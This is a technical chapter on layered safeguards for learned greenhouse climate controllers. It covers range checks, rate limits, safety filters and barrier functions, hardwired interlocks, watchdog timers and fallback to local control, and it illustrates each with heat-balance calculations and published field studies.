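A learned controller that plans to stay within its limits can still send a dangerous command if its model is wrong, its thermometer has failed or its code has a bug. Other layers need to check each command on its way to the equipment. One layer, the safety filter, uses a model to predict what a command will do and changes it if the result would be unsafe. The last layer, the interlock, is a simple device that works independently of the learned controller and forces equipment into a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold.

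| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Impossible or extreme values | Harmful combinations of permitted values |
| Rate limit | Sudden jumps | Slow drift towards a bad value |
| Safety filter | Combinations that its model predicts will breach a limit | Errors in its model or its sensors |
| Process-computer rules | Storms, frost and overloads, whatever the controller commands | A wrong sensor reading, or a crash of the process computer |
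| Hardwired interlock | Failures of all the software before it | Hazards with no simple threshold |

A controller that only sends heating and ventilation lines to the process computer can often do without a safety filter, because the computer's temperature rules already close the vents when the greenhouse is cold. The filter matters when the controller commands the vents and heating directly or can set their minimum outputs.

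### Range checks and rate limits

A range check compares each value with a fixed minimum and maximum. It should run on the process computer or on a small separate one, because a bug in the learned controller could disable a check inside the same program.

A limit check can miss a failed calculation, depending on how the check is written. When a calculation fails, for example by dividing zero by zero, software often stores a special value called "not a number", which in most programming languages is neither above nor below any limit. A rule that rejects heating lines below 10 °C or above 22 °C therefore lets this value through, while a rule that accepts only values from 10 to 22 °C stops it.

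A range check does not depend on the controller's model, so it still works when the model is wrong. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a test in an occupied house in Indiana, where an RL controller sent hourly setpoints to a heat pump's thermostat. The controller updated its model every night, and during the month-long trial the model's estimate of solar heating became negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. A fixed minimum setpoint, checked outside the controller, would still apply despite such an error.

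But a minimum setpoint does not guarantee the air temperature. In the Indiana house, the thermostat and the learned controller measured air temperature in different places. In a greenhouse, a minimum heating setpoint of 10 °C does not keep the air at 10 °C if the boiler is too small or the vents are open.

A rate limit restricts how far a value can move in one step. It prevents a misread digit from dropping the heating line from 18 to 13 °C at once, but it only slows a gradual drift. If the line may change by 0.5 °C every five minutes, a faulty controller can still lower it from 18 to 10 °C in 80 minutes. A second limit on the distance from the grower's setting, for example 4 °C, would stop that drift at 14 °C.

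### Permitted commands that chill the house

On a night of −5 °C, the lettuce house settles at only 4.5 °C with full heating and full ventilation (7.5 mm/s), although each command is within its range. To hold 10 °C instead, it has to lose no more than 150 W/m², the maximum heating, across a difference of 15 °C. The cover loses 6.1 W/m² per degree, and each mm/s of ventilation adds 1.29. The highest ventilation rate that keeps the loss this low is:

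V = (150 / 15 − 6.1) / 1.29 = 3.0 mm/s

The same calculation gives a ceiling for other nights.

| Outdoor temperature | Highest ventilation that holds 10 °C with full heating |
|---|---|
| 5 °C | 7.5 mm/s (no restriction) |
| 0 °C | 6.9 mm/s |
| −5 °C | 3.0 mm/s |
| −10 °C | 1.1 mm/s |
| −14.6 °C | 0 |

A process computer that can vary the maximum vent opening with the outdoor temperature could apply this table directly. However, the table is stricter than necessary when the house is warm. If the house started at 20 °C on the −5 °C night, the vents could stay fully open, with full heating, for about half an hour before the air fell to 10 °C. A controller might do this to dry the air.

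### A one-step safety filter

A safety filter can allow such a burst of ventilation because it takes the current temperature into account. Over five minutes, each W/m² of surplus heat warms the lettuce house by about 0.01 °C (300 seconds divided by the heat capacity of 30,000 J/m²/°C). The next temperature, T⁺, is therefore approximately:

T⁺ = T + 0.01 × [Q − (6.1 + 1.29 × V) × (T − Tₒ) + 0.2 × S]

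As before, Q is heating, V ventilation, Tₒ the outdoor temperature and S solar radiation. The filter could simply require T⁺ to be at least 10 °C, but it would then do nothing until the last moment. A better rule limits how quickly the margin above 10 °C may shrink:

T⁺ − 10 ≥ (1 − γ) × (T − 10)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the greenhouse may lose in one step. If γ is 0.2 and the air is at 11 °C, the temperature must be at least 10.8 °C after one step and at least 10.64 °C after two. The table shows how much ventilation this permits at night with full heating when it is −5 °C outside.

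| Air temperature | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 °C | 4.7 mm/s | 7.5 mm/s | 7.5 mm/s |
| 12 °C | 3.9 mm/s | 6.7 mm/s | 7.5 mm/s |
| 11 °C | 3.5 mm/s | 5.0 mm/s | 7.4 mm/s |
| 10 °C | 3.0 mm/s | 3.0 mm/s | 3.0 mm/s |

At 10 °C, every version gives the same ceiling as the heat balance. A larger γ lets the controller run unchanged for longer, then slows the vents more sharply.

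When a command breaks the rule, the filter looks for the smallest change that satisfies it. Because heating and ventilation have different units, it measures each change as a fraction of the actuator's range:

minimise: ((Q − Q_c) / 150)² + ((V − V_c) / 7.5)²

Q_c and V_c are the heating and ventilation that the controller requested. Suppose the air is at 11 °C, γ is 0.2, and the controller requests 150 W/m² of heating and 7.5 mm/s of ventilation. Heating is already at its maximum, so the filter cuts ventilation to 3.5 mm/s. If the controller instead requests 60 W/m² and 4.0 mm/s, the filter raises heating to about 108 W/m² and cuts ventilation to 1.5 mm/s.

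The smallest change is not always the cheapest. In the second case, closing the vents completely would satisfy the rule with only 78 W/m² of heating. The smallest change uses 31 W/m² more, which costs about €40 per hectare per hour at the prices that Liu and colleagues use. To reduce this cost, the developer can give changes in heating more weight than changes in ventilation. On nights below −14.6 °C, no command can hold the house at 10 °C, so the filter needs a fixed response, which is to shut the vents and run the heating at full power.

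### Control barrier functions

The shrinking-margin rule is a simple case of a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive in safe conditions and zero at the limit, like T − 10 in the lettuce house. It counts as a control barrier function if, in every condition covered by the analysis, some available action satisfies:

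dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h is zero. The margin may fall quickly far from the limit, but it must not fall at all at the limit. If the controller's commands vary smoothly enough and always satisfy this inequality, the system will never leave the safe region. If a disturbance pushes it out, satisfying the inequality brings it back.

The requirement that an action be available is easy to overlook because the simplest formula for the smallest correction assumes that actuators have no limits. A greenhouse boiler has a maximum output. On a −20 °C night, T − 10 is not a valid barrier function for the lettuce house, because when the air is at 10 °C, even full heating cannot stop it from cooling further.

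A barrier function acts on every command, unlike the reward penalties described in the previous section. Penalties give no hard guarantee that the controller will stay within its limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, lists barrier functions among the remedies, along with replacing an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one.

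### Predictive safety filters

Looking one step ahead is not enough if the heating responds slowly. Suppose the lettuce house is at 14 °C with the heating off and the vents shut, and it is −5 °C outside. A one-step filter with γ at 0.5 accepts this, because the air will still be at 12.8 °C in five minutes. But if the heating can rise by only 15 W/m² every 15 minutes, as in the study by Morcego and colleagues, the air will fall below the lower limit, to about 7.6 °C, before it recovers, even if the heating starts at once and rises as fast as it can.

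A predictive safety filter checks each command from the learned controller by planning ahead. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes the method for reinforcement learning. At each step, the filter looks for a plan that stays within every limit and ends in a state that a simple, known controller can keep safe indefinitely. Among such plans, it chooses one that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command. If a plan can start with the command itself, the filter passes the command on unchanged.

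In the lettuce house at −5 °C, a suitable end condition is air of at least 10 °C, shut vents and heating of at least 91.5 W/m², the heat loss at 10 °C. To reach this condition from 14 °C without breaching a limit, the heating must already be at about 30 W/m². A filter that plans 90 minutes ahead would therefore have started the heating earlier.

If the search fails at any step, the filter follows the rest of its last successful plan, and when that plan runs out, the simple controller takes over. With a perfect model, the system stays within its limits throughout.

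Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits further at each step of the plan, because errors from an imperfect model accumulate. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without going more than 5 degrees past vertical. Their settings tighten each limit by 2% at the first planned step and by 38% at the twentieth. The controller learned the task in eight attempts without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same controller broke the limits.

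### What model error does to the guarantee

The predictive filter is guaranteed to keep the system safe with a chosen probability if the model error stays below a certain size with that same probability and the filter has a valid plan at the start. The theorem does not cover a jammed vent motor or a broken pane unless the developer accounted for such faults in the error bound.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) deals with disturbances that exceed the bound, after which the search may find no plan that satisfies the limits. The method calculates the smallest relaxation of the limits that makes a plan possible, using slack variables like those in the previous section. Further conditions make the relaxation shrink from step to step, so that the system returns to its original limits. The method was demonstrated on numerical examples, one of them a vehicle.

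With barrier functions, errors have a more gradual effect. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved that under a small persistent disturbance the system stays within a region somewhat larger than the intended one, and that this region grows with the disturbance.

Suppose the lettuce house loses 20% more heat per degree than the filter's model predicts, the vents are shut, and the learned controller always requests less heat than the filter allows. At −5 °C outside and with a 10 °C limit, the air settles at 9.1 °C when γ is 0.2 and at 9.6 °C when γ is 0.5. The lower γ makes the filter intervene earlier but results in a larger breach, because γ also sets how strongly the filter corrects the temperature once the air is below the limit.

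Adding a margin to the limit corrects this. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) designs controllers around the enlarged region instead of the ideal one. In the lettuce house, raising the filter's limit from 10 to 11 °C would keep the actual air temperature at 10.1 °C despite the extra heat loss.

Sensor errors have a similar effect. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats an error in the measured state as an error in the action, because the filter chooses an action that suits the measured conditions rather than the actual ones. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too high, the filter with γ at 0.2 lets the air settle at about 9.3 °C while the display shows 10.3 °C.

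Liu and colleagues avoided step-by-step filters partly because such filters typically need a very precise model. For temperature, that requirement seems overstated, since a margin of one degree covers a 20% error in heat loss. Humidity is harder because it depends on how much water the crop gives off, which changes as the plants grow. A filter that prevents frost is therefore much more realistic than one that prevents wet leaves.

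Another option is to omit the filter and check the learned controller once, after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) estimates from recorded data how strongly a building's temperature can react to changes, calculates the same for the neural network's commands, and uses both bounds to certify that the temperature stays within a safe range. The certificate applies only while the building behaves as it did in the records, so a new screen or a leaking roof would invalidate it. Retraining the controller would also invalidate it.

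### Replacing a command instead of correcting it

A filter can also discard an unsafe command and use a simple rule instead. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues call this method SafeFallback in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (2022). They tested it on a simulated energy system with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, wind and solar power, a battery and a hot-water store. An RL controller chose the output of the controllable equipment every 15 minutes.

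The main constraint was that heat production had to match demand to within 15%, a tolerance that the researchers acknowledge is relatively wide. SafeFallback works in four steps:

1. The RL controller proposes an output for each machine.
2. Models trained on past data predict how much heat those outputs will produce.
3. If the total is within the tolerance, the command goes ahead. Otherwise a fixed rule runs the CHP first and uses the boiler for the rest.
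4. During training, the RL controller receives the normal reward for the command that ran, plus a penalty for any command that the check rejected.

Ceusters and colleagues compared this with three alternatives: no filter, OptLayer (a filter that finds the nearest permitted command), and GiveSafe (a method that makes the controller propose new commands until one passes). The mismatch in the table is the gap between heat production and demand. The score combines energy cost and comfort, and 100% is the score of the trained controller without a filter.

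| Method | Mismatch before training | Mismatch after training | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 146.0% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 100% |
| OptLayer | 15.6% | 10.4% | 77.8% | 104.0% |
| GiveSafe | 15.0% | 10.0% | 82.8% | 98.2% |
| SafeFallback | 7.0% | 10.1% | 94.6% | 102.9% |

The unfiltered controller was still unsafe after 15 simulated years of training. SafeFallback kept within the tolerance from the first day, when the controller's commands were still random and the fixed rule was mostly in control. Its mismatch then rose from 7.0% to 10.1% as the controller learned to use more of the tolerance to save money.

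The paper calls this a hard guarantee, but the check applies to predicted heat, so the actual heat can still fall outside the tolerance if the prediction is wrong. When the researchers replaced two of the trained models with simpler equations, the initial mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. OptLayer, which used simpler equations throughout, slightly exceeded the 15% tolerance before training. A narrower tolerance in the check can compensate for such errors.

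A greenhouse's process computer already contains a suitable fixed rule. With a heating line of 15 °C and a proportional band of 6 °C, it would replace the earlier request for 60 W/m² and 4.0 mm/s at 11 °C with 100 W/m² and shut vents. This would use slightly less heat than the smallest correction and bring the next temperature to 11.0 °C instead of 10.8 °C. But the greenhouse would lose all the ventilation that the controller requested, perhaps to dry the air.

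### Safety filters on real and emulated buildings

The evidence from physical tests of safety filters comes from buildings and energy systems. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor to these methods on four copies of a house's electrical installation, each with solar panels, a battery and an emulated car charger. The controllers made decisions every 15 minutes, and the filter corrected their commands every five seconds.

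The RL controller, which was still training, exceeded the grid limit by a total of 593.9 watt-hours despite the filter, while a decision-tree controller exceeded it by 27.1. RL also cost 25.5% more than the other methods. Ruddick and colleagues found that the filter helped every controller, but they call it "error-prone" and consider online training safe only if the constraint functions are accurate.

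A filter can also hide a bad controller. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Earns the Safety?* with detailed simulations of two heated buildings. Each command passed through a barrier-function filter and then a second layer that kept commands close to those in past operating records. Wang scored the predicted temperature violations before and after the two layers. For an ordinary rule-based controller, the score fell from 0.736 to 0.302, so a test of the final commands alone would have made the controller look much safer than it was.

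For all six learned controllers, violation scores were higher after the two guards than before, in one case rising from 0.028 to 0.159. The second guard probably caused the increase, since it altered the commands of every learned controller but none of the rule-based controller's. Without that guard, however, one learned controller chose settings that were each within range but together used 2.6 million kilowatt-hours in the simulation, compared with 586 kilowatt-hours when the guard was on.

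A greenhouse should therefore record each command twice, as the controller sent it and as the equipment received it. If the filter corrects the controller every cold night, the controller has not learned the limit, and only the filter is protecting the crop.

### The order of the layers

Wang's result also shows that a later layer can undo an earlier layer's correction. A rate limit placed after a safety filter can easily do this. Suppose the lettuce house is at 11 °C with full heating and fully open vents, and the filter reduces the ventilation command to 3.5 mm/s. If the rate limit allows the command to change by only 10% of its range every five minutes, ventilation is 6.75 mm/s in the first step and 6.0 mm/s in the second, and the air is at 9.5 °C after ten minutes.

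The range check should come first, because the filter cannot process a value that is not a number. The rate limit should come next and apply to the controller's ordinary commands. The filter follows and must account for how fast the equipment can move. Its corrections then go to the process computer without a further rate limit. If any later step changes the command, the software should rerun the filter's prediction on the final version.

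### The process computer's rules

The process computer applies its own rules after all of these checks, using current readings. It can respond to a gust or an overload between two decisions of the learned controller, without needing a prediction.

The climate computer's protective rules must take priority over every setting that the learned controller can change. The settings screen doesn't make clear whether they do. A minimum vent opening of 10% might override the frost rule on one model of computer but not on another. The grower can test this by setting the minimum to 10%, briefly raising the frost trigger above the current temperature, and watching whether the vents close fully.

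The main weakness of these rules is that they usually share sensors with the layers before them. If the only thermometer sticks at 15 °C on a freezing night, the learned controller requests little heat, the filter predicts a safe temperature, and the frost rule never triggers. A second thermometer helps if the process computer compares the two. When they differ by more than about 1 °C, the computer should raise an alarm and use the lower reading to check for frost and the higher one to check for overheating.

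### Hardwired interlocks

An interlock protects against failure of the process computer. For frost protection, it can be a mechanical thermostat wired directly to a back-up heater. When the air cools to the trigger temperature, a contact closes and the heater starts, whether or not any computer is running. Software cannot change the thermostat's setting, so the setting is also protected from faulty updates and intruders on the network.

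IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants and similar industries, treats the sensor, the logic and the valve or motor as parts of one safety system. It requires that system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a failure in the control system does not compromise the protection. The standard was not written for greenhouses, but its reasoning about parts shared between the two systems applies to them.

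A separate frost thermostat gives less protection if it shares a thermometer with the process computer. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer fails to start the heating on one cold night in 1,000 and the thermostat fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one cold night in 100,000. But if both devices use the same thermometer, and it sticks on one cold night in 2,000, they fail together at least 50 times as often.

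| Shared part | How both protections fail | Independent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A stuck thermometer shows 15 °C to both | Mechanical thermostat at crop height |
| Logic | A crash or a bad update stops both | Relay with no software |
| Power | A power cut stops both | Battery, generator, or a valve that a spring closes |
| Equipment | The boiler that both rely on breaks down | Separate back-up heater |

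Power loss needs the most thought, because equipment does not always move to a safe state without power. CO2 dosing is simple to protect. A separate sensor keeps a relay closed while the concentration is acceptable, and the relay powers a valve that a spring closes when the current stops. Dosing therefore stops if CO2 is too high, a wire breaks or the power fails. Vents usually stay where they are when the power fails, so a storm interlock needs a battery or generator powerful enough to close them. A back-up heater may also need electricity for its fan and ignition.

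Full independence is often impossible because few greenhouses have a second set of vent motors. If a motor jams, the learned controller, the process computer and the interlock all lose the ability to move its vents. But a storm interlock with its own wind sensor, relay and power supply shares only the motors with the controller and the process computer.

Interlocks are also crude. A thermostat responds to a cold draught as it would to a frost, and one with a single switching temperature would turn the heater on and off every few minutes. It should therefore have two switching temperatures, for example starting the heater at 5 °C and stopping it at 7 °C. After a CO2 interlock shuts off the supply, the supply should stay off until somebody has found the fault and reset the interlock.

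Two interlocks can also require opposite actions. On a hot, windy day, an overheating interlock would open the vents while the storm interlock would close them. The wiring has to give one of them priority, and it should be the storm interlock, because broken glass can injure people and the crop can survive some heat.

The interlock should send a one-way signal to the other layers when it acts. Otherwise the learned controller may respond to the warmth from the back-up heater by opening the vents.

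## Falling back to local control

When the learned controller fails, the heating, vents, lamps and irrigation still need sensible settings for hours or days. An interlock can keep the greenhouse from freezing but can't provide these settings, so a fallback mode supplies them from equipment on site. Greenhouse trials have documented few such handovers in detail, and most of the field evidence therefore comes from the heating and cooling of buildings.

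### Safeguards in data centres and chiller plants

In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best ones back to the data centre. Gamble and Gao (2018) list its eight safeguards in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

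| Google's safeguard | Nearest equivalent in a greenhouse |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety limits | Process computer compares sensor readings with the limits |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach | Switch to stored settings that suit the season |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | Gradual change of the heating line |
| Two layers of checks on every action, one in the AI system and one on site | Limits in the learned controller, range checks on the process computer |
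| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | Watchdog timer |
| Uncertainty estimates that rule out low-confidence actions | Several models that must roughly agree |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | Ordinary rules of the process computer |
| Human override at any time | Grower's switch |

Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, but not how often the system fell back or how well each safeguard worked. Their list of safeguards is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence that the safeguards work. The neutral state needs the most adaptation for greenhouses, because the main danger in a data centre is overheating from servers that constantly give off heat, while a greenhouse can freeze on a winter night.

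Luo and colleagues describe the switch in more detail in their account of the later chiller trials by DeepMind and Trane. The building's existing rules ran the plant by default, and the RL controller's recommendations had no effect until an operator switched AI control on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the controller breached a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. The researchers and the building-management provider could also withdraw the controller manually. After that, Trane had to switch AI control on again before the controller could resume.

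To compare the two methods, the trials alternated daily between the rules and the RL controller for about three months at each site, so the fallback rules ran every other day. In a greenhouse where the fallback runs only in emergencies, its settings may be left over from an earlier season without anyone noticing.

Recent practice also keeps the old controls in place. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a field test in an occupied home, where an off-site computer sent water-temperature setpoints to a heat pump. The heat pump kept its internal controller and its default mode. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, advises operators of critical infrastructure to make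 sure any AI-controlled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so in advance.

### What should trigger an exit

The process computer, or a small device beside it, should decide when to withdraw the learned controller, because a crashed program cannot report its own failure and a cloud monitor cannot help when the connection is down. The values below are examples for the winter tomato house.

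| Trigger | Example test |
|---|---|
| Lost connection | No newly calculated settings for 16 minutes |
| Stale data | Newest air temperature is more than 15 minutes old |
| Implausible data | Two air thermometers differ by more than 2 °C for 15 minutes |
| Solver failure | Three failed calculations in a row |
| No permitted action | The limits rule out every candidate |
| Limit breached beyond tolerance | Air more than 2 °C below the night minimum for 30 minutes, with heating to spare |
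| Outside the training range | Forecast colder than any night in the training data |
| Equipment not responding | Vents shut for an hour after a command to open |

MPC can continue after a single solver failure. The last plan covers several hours, so the controller can apply the next step of that plan and try again. The forecast behind the plan gets older with each step, so the example allows only three failures.

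When a limit is breached, the system must check whether the fallback would do any better before switching to it. On a −20 °C night, the lettuce house reaches only 4.6 °C under full heating, whichever controller is running. If the air is too cold with the heating already at its maximum and the vents shut, the grower needs an alarm, because switching controllers will not warm the crop. If the heating is only at 40%, the process computer should take over.

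Weather outside the training range is the only trigger that can be forecast. A neural network gives an answer for any input, including weather absent from its training data. If the coldest night in that data was −8 °C and the forecast for 4 am is −12 °C, the process computer should take over in the afternoon, while staff are still there and the pipes have time to warm up. Checking each input separately misses unusual combinations, such as strong sun with all the vents shut for a storm. Measuring disagreement between several models, as in the chiller trials, catches some of these.

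Equipment faults are harder to classify. Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, report on a California office building that MPC controlled for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. During a wildfire, operators closed the outdoor-air dampers, and the controller malfunctioned because it still treated outdoor air as available. The researchers then added a wildfire mode that sets the minimum and maximum outdoor air to zero. A greenhouse controller would malfunction in the same way if a storm rule held the vents shut for a day and its model didn't include that rule.

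In the same building, three cooling compressors later failed. The researchers entered the fault by lowering the controller's maximum cooling power to 0% in one unit and 50% in another. The controller then blew cold outdoor air through the building all night to prepare for the next warm day. Under the building's ordinary rules, some zones overheated while the compressors were out. Keeping the controller in charge may therefore be better than falling back if the fault can be entered as a changed limit, but otherwise the fallback is safer.

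### Disconnected and stuck sensors

Tran reports that during early tests at Great Lakes Greenhouses, disconnected leaf-temperature sensors sent abnormally low readings. A loose sensor that reads 0 °C, far below the dew point in a heated greenhouse, would make the whole crop appear wet, and the controller might heat and ventilate for hours to dry plants that were already dry. Koidra's engineers added filters that detect and ignore missing or extreme readings, and Tran also recommends installing duplicate sensors.

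Whether the controller can run without a sensor depends on what that sensor measures. If a leaf sensor fails, the controller can estimate condensation from air temperature and humidity, with a wider margin. If the only air thermometer fails, neither the controller nor the process computer has a basis for controlling heating or ventilation, so the fallback needs access to a second thermometer.

Luo and colleagues found missing values, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units in their chiller data. Their software filled short gaps with a recent reading no older than a configurable limit. Automatic checks caught many of the faults, but the team found others only by watching the controller closely or noticing that it had dropped out.

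The heat balance helps set a threshold for jumps. With the vents fully open, 15 °C inside and −5 °C outside, the air in the lettuce house cools by about 3 °C in five minutes, so a recorded drop of 8 °C in that time is almost certainly a fault. A drop of 4 °C is less clear, because a newly opened screen can release cold air onto the thermometer. The software should therefore wait for the second sensor to confirm the drop. A stuck sensor is easier to recognise, because real air temperature rarely stays the same to a tenth of a degree for an hour, particularly around sunrise.

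### How long the greenhouse can wait

The time available for detecting a failure and restoring the heat follows from the heat balance. With no heating and no sun, the air cools from T₀ to T₁ in

t = (C / H) × ln((T₀ − Tₒ) / (T₁ − Tₒ))

C is the heat capacity, 30,000 J/m²/°C. H is the heat loss per degree, 6.1 W/m² with the vents shut and about 15.8 W/m² with them fully open. Tₒ is the outdoor temperature. With the vents shut, C / H is 4,918 seconds, or 82 minutes, so air at 15 °C cools to 5 °C in 82 × ln(20 / 10) = 57 minutes when it is −5 °C outside.

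| Outdoor temperature | From 15 to 5 °C, vents shut | From 15 to 5 °C, vents fully open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 90 minutes | 35 minutes |
| −5 °C | 57 minutes | 22 minutes |
| −10 °C | 42 minutes | 16 minutes |
| −15 °C | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |

The version of the model that Liu and colleagues use represents stored heat only through air temperature, with no separate term for the soil or the water in the pipes. But the 4.1 cubic metres of air above each square metre of floor can hold only about 5,300 J per degree, so the model's 30,000 J must include other things that warm and cool with the air. The reading on a thermometer hanging in the air may therefore fall faster than the formula predicts during the first few minutes, and more slowly later.

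The next table changes one assumption at a time in the −5 °C example with the vents shut. The added values are rough, but they show which omissions matter.

| Assumption | Time to reach 5 °C |
|---|---|
| Original model | 57 minutes |
| Wind and leaks raise the heat loss by 30% | 44 minutes |
| Soil releases a steady 30 W/m² | 89 minutes |
| A closed thermal screen cuts the heat loss by 40% | 95 minutes |
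| Pipes contain 2 litres of water per square metre at 50 °C | About 110 minutes |

The hot water in the pipes nearly doubles the time, but only if the heating was on when the failure happened. After a sunny afternoon the pipes may be cold, so a grower should plan for 57 minutes, or 44 on a windy site, and then measure the actual time by turning the heating off for half an hour on a cool night when the crop can tolerate it.

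### A watchdog timer

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives from the learned controller. If the timer reaches its limit, the process computer takes over. Blum and colleagues (2022) describe a watchdog that protected the California office building during the first 31 days of MPC. The controller calculated new setpoints every ten minutes, and a separate program sent the latest ones every minute, so a brief loss of connection did no harm. The building's own system checked the range and rate of change of each setpoint. A selector then passed either the controller's values or the default values to the equipment.

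The timeout is 20 minutes in the description of the design but 10 minutes in the account of actual failures. In one failure, maintenance on the building-management system interrupted communication. The watchdog restored the default control after 10 minutes, and the MPC controller resumed automatically when the connection came back about 30 minutes later. In another, the controller's database server shut down, and the watchdog again restored the default control after 10 minutes. The next day, the researchers restarted the database on a new server, then restarted the controller.

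Sending setpoints separately from calculating them has a weakness. If the optimiser stops but the sending program keeps running, it could repeat the last plan every minute and keep restarting the timer. A greenhouse watchdog should therefore respond only to new calculations:

1. The learned controller attaches a serial number to each calculation, along with the time of the newest sensor reading it used.
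2. The process computer checks that the number has increased, the reading is recent and every setting is within its range.
3. If all three checks pass, it applies the settings and restarts the timer.
4. If the timer runs out, it switches to the fallback settings and alerts the grower.
5. It then ignores the learned controller until the conditions for its return are met.

The timeout has to be long enough to ignore ordinary network faults. Suppose the controller sends a message every five minutes and one in 100 goes missing at random. Two in a row would go missing about once a month, but three in a row only about once in ten years. Real losses come in bursts, for instance while a router restarts, so three missed messages is a sensible minimum before falling back to local control. A 16-minute timeout expires just after the third missed message.

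The timeout also has to be short enough for the fallback to act before harm begins. If the boiler takes 10 minutes to warm the crop, the longest timeout is the cooling time minus 10 minutes. At −10 °C outside, this gives 32 minutes with the vents shut, but only 6 minutes if they are stuck fully open.

When a learned controller changes setpoints, the process computer still closes the vents if the house is cold, so a 16-minute timeout is short enough. A controller that commands the vents directly needs a timeout of about 5 minutes and has to send a new command every minute or so to avoid false alarms. Even with the shorter timeout, the air could fall to 5 °C on a −15 °C night before the boiler had warmed the crop, so the frost rule must keep working while the timer runs.

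### When holding the last setting is dangerous

The simplest fallback is to keep the last settings. They are reasonable for a few minutes, and the greenhouse uses them anyway until the watchdog times out. They become dangerous when the weather changes or night falls.

Suppose the connection fails on a sunny winter afternoon, when the learned controller has lowered the heating line to 10 °C because the sun provides enough warmth. The process computer uses the rule from the first section, which adds 25 W/m² of heating for each degree below the line, up to 150 W/m². The air settles where this heating equals the heat lost through the cover:

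25 × (10 − T) = 6.1 × (T − Tₒ)

At −10 °C outside, T is 6.1 °C. The tomatoes survive, but the night is 10 °C colder than the grower intended.

A stored seasonal schedule avoids the worst of this. For a target of 16 °C on a typical 5 °C night, the schedule might set the heating line at 18.5 °C. Fixed rules can go further by raising the line as it gets colder outside. To hold 16 °C in this house, the line has to be 16 °C plus 0.244 °C for every degree the outdoor temperature is below 16 °C.

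| Fallback | Air on a 5 °C night | Air on a −10 °C night |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the afternoon's heating line of 10 °C | 9.0 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Seasonal schedule with a line of 18.5 °C | 15.9 °C | 12.9 °C |
| Fixed rule that adjusts for outdoor temperature | 16.0 °C | 14.6 °C, with full heating |

The fixed rule uses more heat, but this matters little because a failure should last hours rather than weeks. The rule still needs updating as the crop grows, because seedlings and fruiting plants need different temperatures.

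Holding the last value is worse for settings that act directly on equipment. Lamps that were on at dusk would stay on all night, wasting electricity and depriving the tomatoes of darkness. An irrigation interval chosen for bright sun would overwater the plants after sunset. A minimum vent opening of 10% would stay in place even though the new heating and ventilation lines no longer require it. The process computer therefore has to replace every setting the learned controller could change, including the minimum outputs.

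| Setting | Fallback for the winter tomato house |
|---|---|
| Heating line | Holds 16 °C at night and 18 °C by day, adjusted for outdoor temperature |
| Ventilation line | At least 2 °C above the heating line |
| Minimum pipe temperature and vent opening | None |
| CO2 dosing | Off |
| Lamps | Fixed hours, if the electrical load allows |
| Thermal screen | Closed at night, open for snow |
| Irrigation | Daytime schedule with a minimum daily amount |

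A plan calculated in advance, like the 48-hour one that Blue Radix's software stores, can be a good intermediate step. For the first few hours it is probably better than a seasonal schedule, because it uses the latest forecast. It should expire once the outdoor temperature differs from that forecast by more than, say, 3 °C.

Switching everything off is the wrong fallback for a winter greenhouse, although it suits other equipment. *TALOS (Total Automation of LabVIEW Operations for Science)* (2024) describes a control system for a physics experiment that idles everything when its watchdog messages are too old, which limits the damage from a hardware fault. Trellis' *Intelligent Climate Control for Greenhouses* advertises a similar response to lost sensor data: the vents open slightly, the heaters go off and the fans come on. This could prevent overheating in summer, but on a −5 °C night, a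 lettuce house at 15 °C with its heating off and its vents only 10% open would freeze in about 100 minutes, even without fans.

### Smoothing the handover

A sudden change of settings can harm the crop even when the new settings are right. Suppose the greenhouse air is at 14 °C and the outside air at 5 °C, with the heating running steadily at 55 W/m². The fallback's heating setpoint of 18.7 °C would immediately raise the heating to about 118 W/m², and the greenhouse air would begin to warm at 7.5 °C an hour, which could cause condensation on the fruit.

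The process computer can avoid the jump by starting from the heating power already in use. At 14 °C, a heating line of 16.2 °C produces 55 W/m². If the line then rises by 0.5 °C every ten minutes, it reaches 18.7 °C after 50 minutes, and the air warms by about 2.4 °C an hour. The computer should raise the line gradually only when no hard limit is close. If the air is below 10 °C or a storm is approaching, it should act immediately.

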